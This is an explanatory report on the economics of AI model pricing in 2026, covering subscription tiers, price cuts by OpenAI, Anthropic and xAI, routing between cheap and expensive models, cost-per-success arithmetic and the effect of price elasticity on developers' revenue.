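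Most individuals buy a subscription instead. According to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, the $20 Pro plan includes most Claude models but charges extra for Fable, while the $100 Max plan lets subscribers use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit. Max also allows five times as much use as Pro, so it's unclear from an upgrade whether the subscriber wanted a better model or more use.

### The price cuts of September 2026

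In September, three American developers released new models within two days and advertised all of them partly on cost. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that xAI released Grok 4.7 on a Monday and lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the earlier cost for its top business customers, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

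*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) explains that OpenAI calculated the 50% cut from promotional prices. Compared with the original GPT-5.6 prices, Sol's output price fell by two thirds and Luna's by more than nine tenths, both in under three months. OpenAI said improvements in caching and in running the models made the cuts possible.

Anthropic's 40% figure is the saving per task, and the price per token fell by only 20%. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that the new model also uses fewer tokens per task and that Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 60%. A cache stores the work a model has already done on a piece of text. An agent rereads its whole context at every step, mostly from the cache, so cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work, according to Anthropic.

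If cache reads made up half of a customer's Opus 5 bill, the new prices alone would reduce the bill to

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

of its old level, a saving of 40% with no reduction in tokens. A customer who sends short, unrelated requests and never uses the cache would save only 20% from the price change, plus whatever the model saves by writing less.

The opposite happened with Anthropic's smallest model. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) says the model costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5, but its price per token is 90% lower, so a typical task must use about two and a half times as many tokens. Some of the extra tokens may be reasoning, which would make Haiku 5.5 another case of test-time compute adding to the customer's bill.

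Comparisons of cost per task avoid this difficulty, but the seller chooses which rival model to include. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol solved 68.8% of the problems on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, at about 80% lower cost per task than Claude Fable 5, which solved 69.9%. It also reported that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on a test of business workflows at 9% of the cost. But Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with a better and cheaper model on the day OpenAI announced these results.

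### Why shares of tokens and shares of spending differ

By volume, customers seem to favour cheap models. OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models, publishes a ranking of them by use. According to Mills, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was first in late September after its use jumped 172% in a week.

V4.1-Flash is one of the few popular models whose size is known. It uses at most 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters on each token, so the most-used model on OpenRouter was cheap to run, although its total size was not small. Some of the jump may not reflect customers' choices, since DeepSeek had just redirected V4-Pro's requests to V4.1-Flash.

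Customers' choices look quite different when measured by spending. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, said business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). That was too little to threaten the leading American developers. Kharazian said adoption tends to spike when a new Chinese model attracts attention.

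Much of this difference comes from the gap in price per token. TechNews' *企業棄「最強」投「最省」，高達 80% 算力將轉向平價小模型* (2026) forecast in June that up to 80% of computing power would move to cheap small models. Suppose that customers get 80% of their output tokens from a model that costs $0.50 per million and 20% from one that costs $40. For every 100 million tokens, they spend 80 × $0.50 = $40 on the cheap model and 20 × $40 = $800 on the expensive one. The cheap model therefore gets under 5% of the spending, and it would need almost 99% of the tokens to get half.

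Price cuts widen the gap. If customers had doubled their use of Luna after the July cut, its share of tokens would have risen, but OpenAI would have earned 60% less from it.

The two sources also cover different buyers. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than average. Large companies may instead buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider. Neither source covers companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware, because those companies pay for chips and electricity rather than tokens.

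The share of tokens each tier receives helps estimate how much routine work people give to cheap models. The share of spending better reflects the value buyers expect from each tier, but it understates the benefit of cheap models because a customer who pays $40 for a job may have been willing to pay far more.

### Work that small models do well enough

The strongest evidence for small models comes from narrow tasks that a company repeats many times. Airbnb uses a model to screen users' content for violations of its policy on transparent pricing. Its software calls the model thousands of times a minute and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, compares a fine-tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters against larger models on 10,000 examples not used in its training. The small model matched the quality of the leading commercial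 models in under 100 milliseconds, at roughly 1% of the cost.

Small open-weight models often missed distinctions that mattered to Airbnb until its engineers fine-tuned them. The saving therefore came from both the models' small size and the post-training, on a task where the company had plenty of its own examples.

A 12-billion-parameter model from Backbase, which sells software to banks, also beat a commercial model, GPT-4.1, in live use at a large American financial institution. Its resolution rate for customer queries was 7.1 percentage points higher in a sample of 3,297 interactions over seven months, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*. This is weaker evidence than Airbnb's about what a bank should buy now, because Backbase ran the study itself and GPT-4.1 was more than a year old when Backbase published the result.

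For less repetitive work, low prices can change what people ask a model to do. Revolut, a financial technology company, first used Google's Gemini to look up information and read documentation, then gave its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some engineers used many tokens without a clear return, so the company set limits, and engineers saved their tokens for difficult coding. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) describes how Revolut moved to open-weight GLM models on its own chips and kept the leading commercial models for exceptions. Engineers could then use AI freely for the email, tickets and documents that go with coding.

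After one of these changes, Revolut's measure of coding time improved by about 60%, and the time from starting a feature to having it ready improved by about 70%. The company didn't separate the new model's effect from other causes, but this is still a plausible example of a cheaper model being more useful because people use it more.

Cost also decides whether some products are viable. The personalised news page that French-Owen built cost about $1 a day with the previous generation of models and ten cents a day with Luna. That is $30 a month for each reader before any other expense, compared with $3.

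Most firms had not moved this far by August 2026. PwC's chief AI engineer told Kulp that open-weight models were one of the top three topics with clients but he had not seen them used at scale. They can be expensive to set up, since a firm has to choose, host and test a model itself. Businesses also worry that some of the models come from China. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said interest was greatest among regulated firms that want to keep data on their own machines, and among firms whose AI products already have enough traffic for costs to matter.

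### How a router divides the work

A company doesn't have to choose one size for everything. It can use a router, which typically works like this:

1. A request arrives, along with any limits on cost or speed.
2. A small model or a set of rules estimates how difficult the request is.
3. The router sends it to the cheapest model that it expects to do the job.
4. If the company has a way to check the answer, such as running a program's tests, the router sends failures to a more capable model.
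5. The company records which answers succeeded and adjusts the estimates in step 2.

A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.16 on the top model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The same request costs $0.002 on the cheap model, at $0.10 and $0.50 per million.

| Method | Cheap model | Top model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model for everything | – | $160.00 | $160.00 |
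| Router sends 800 to the cheap model, 200 to the top one | $1.60 | $32.00 | $33.60 |
| Cheap model tries all 1,000, top model redoes 200 | $2.00 | $32.00 | $34.00 |

Both routing methods reduce the bill by 79%. Trying the cheap model first on every request costs only 40 cents more than predicting difficulty in advance, so it is better when checking answers is cheap and the customers who sent the 200 harder requests can wait for a second attempt.

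The top model accounts for about 95% of the remaining cost. Halving the cheap model's price would save less than a dollar, while sending 150 requests to the top model instead of 200 would save about $8. But errors can cancel the $126.40 saving from routing. If the router leaves 30 difficult requests with the cheap model and it gets them wrong, the company loses money overall once each error costs more than about $4.20.

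Switching models in the middle of a long task can also cost more than it saves, because one model can't use another's cache. Suppose an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of context with Fable 5.2. Reading them from the cache costs $0.04 per step. Switching to Opus 5.5, which is half the price, means caching the whole context again for $1.00. Opus then has to write about 48,000 tokens before its lower output price makes up the difference. Routers therefore suit separate requests better than steps within one long session.

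Ramp also sells a router, which it says reduces costs by 40% on average. In one example it shows, a job cost $45.62 instead of $297.85, a saving of 85%. The average is the better guide to what a customer might save, though both figures come from Ramp.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that combined routing with better instructions. On a banking benchmark, different models given the same prompt were prone to different failures. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model. The article reports success on tasks not used for tuning, and the full cost of running the models, for three budgets.

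The 7% excludes developers' time. A company that spends $100,000 a month on a leading model could save $93,000, which would justify a lot of engineering, but one that spends $1,000 would save $930, perhaps a day or two of a developer's pay. The method also works only if there is a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a bank would have to build its own way to recognise failures with real customers.

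Users disliked the best-known router, part of GPT-5, when it appeared in August 2025. Some who protested the model's release suspected that the router was giving them cheaper models.

Their suspicion was reasonable, whether or not it was correct. A subscriber pays a flat fee, so OpenAI keeps the savings when its router sends a request to a cheaper model, and the subscriber gets the worse answer if the router is wrong. A company that routes its own API requests bears both the cost and the errors, so it has a reason to balance them. The protests are good evidence that people dislike a choice they can't see or reverse, but weak evidence of how often the router picked the wrong model.

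### When the more expensive model is cheaper

Programmers are the clearest example of customers who keep buying the top tier. French-Owen is one of them, despite having written favorably about small models. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code in companies at about $13 per developer per active day. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, that equals 13 minutes of work, so a model that doubles the bill pays for itself if it saves the developer another 15 minutes a day.

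One reason an expensive model can save money is that it needs fewer attempts. If each attempt costs c in tokens and h to check, and succeeds with probability p, then

cost per success = (c + h) / p.

Anthropic reports success rates of 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. To illustrate the choice between them, we assume that each attempt costs $5 in tokens with Opus and $10 with Fable, and that someone paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the result.

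| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $5 | $10 |
| Checking per attempt | $15 | $15 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 41.3% |
| Attempts per success | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost per success | $94 | $61 |

Fable has the lower cost per success, although its tokens cost twice as much as Opus's. Opus would have the lower cost per success if its success rate rose above 20 × 0.413 / 25, or about 33%.

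Without the checking cost, the two would be almost equal, at $23.50 for Opus and $24.20 for Fable, and Opus would be the better value as long as it succeeded more than 20.7% of the time. Adding 33 cents of checking per attempt is enough to make Fable the better value. This is why a programmer who has to read every line may prefer the expensive model, while a company with automatic tests prefers the cheap one.

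The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A benchmark score is a share of tasks, though, and a model that has failed a task once may fail it every time. If so, extra attempts are wasted and a person has to finish the job. The more expensive model is then worth buying when

(difference in success rate) × (cost of a failure) > (extra cost of tokens).

The table applies this to four of Anthropic's results, again assuming that Fable costs $5 more per task.

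| Test | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Fable is worth it if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 45.5% | 49.1% | $139 |
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 62.3% | 69.9% | $66 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 42.5% | 51.4% | $56 |
| Remote Labor Index | 21.3% | 41.3% | $25 |

At $60 an hour, these thresholds equal 25 minutes to a little over two hours of a person's work. Many programming errors take longer than that to find and fix, especially if they reach customers, while most mistakes in a routine summary take much less time. Anthropic recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work and keep Fable for ambitious technical projects.

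Buyers may also misjudge the difference when they try both models. On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% against a list of requirements and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but Opus was slightly ahead in Elo points, 1800 to 1785. A customer comparing finished documents might see no reason to pay double, even if Fable's more often contain everything they need. When buyers can't easily check the work, their purchases therefore have the same weakness as preference votes.

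Customers who pay for the top model don't always get its answers. Anthropic's safeguards redirect many biology and cybersecurity requests from Fable to less capable Opus models, so a security researcher gets less for the higher price.

### What lower prices mean for developers' revenue

If a developer halves its price, customers have to use twice as many tokens to keep its revenue the same. After an 80% cut like Luna's in July, they have to use five times as many. Economists describe this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε. If use is proportional to price^(−ε), then

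revenue is proportional to price^(1 − ε).

Revenue rises after a price cut if ε is greater than 1 and falls if ε is less than 1. Halving the price raises revenue by about 15% when ε is 1.2 and lowers it by about 13% when ε is 0.8.

Demand across the market as a whole appears fairly elastic. Mills cites a report from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that lower prices per token were increasing use and that total spending on AI was still rising. The models also improved as they got cheaper, which would have raised demand even at the old prices, so only part of the increase may be a response to price.

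Unlike the market as a whole, an individual developer can gain customers from rivals by cutting prices, but only until the rivals respond. xAI's competitors responded in a day. A developer can also lose revenue to its own cheaper products. A customer who moves from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6 Sol pays a quarter as much per token, so OpenAI earns the same amount only if the customer uses four times as many tokens.

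Price cuts reduce gross profit more sharply than revenue. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 serving them, for a gross profit of $6. If it halves the price and its costs stay the same, it keeps only $1 and must sell six times as many tokens to earn the same profit. If its serving costs also halve, it keeps $3 and must sell only twice as many. OpenAI said better caching and serving allowed its September price cuts, which suggests something closer to the second case, but how much margin it gave up depends on how much it saved.

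Mills says the price war puts pressure on margins at OpenAI and Anthropic, which need growing revenue to justify their valuations. Companies that sell computing power are safer because they benefit from extra use whichever model customers choose. Morgan Stanley expects competition from Chinese developers to increase total demand for computing.

The price cuts have since reached the top tier. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic presents it as a much more capable model. Customers who still want the best model therefore also pay less per token, and a developer can no longer count on high top-tier prices to offset low prices in the lower tiers.
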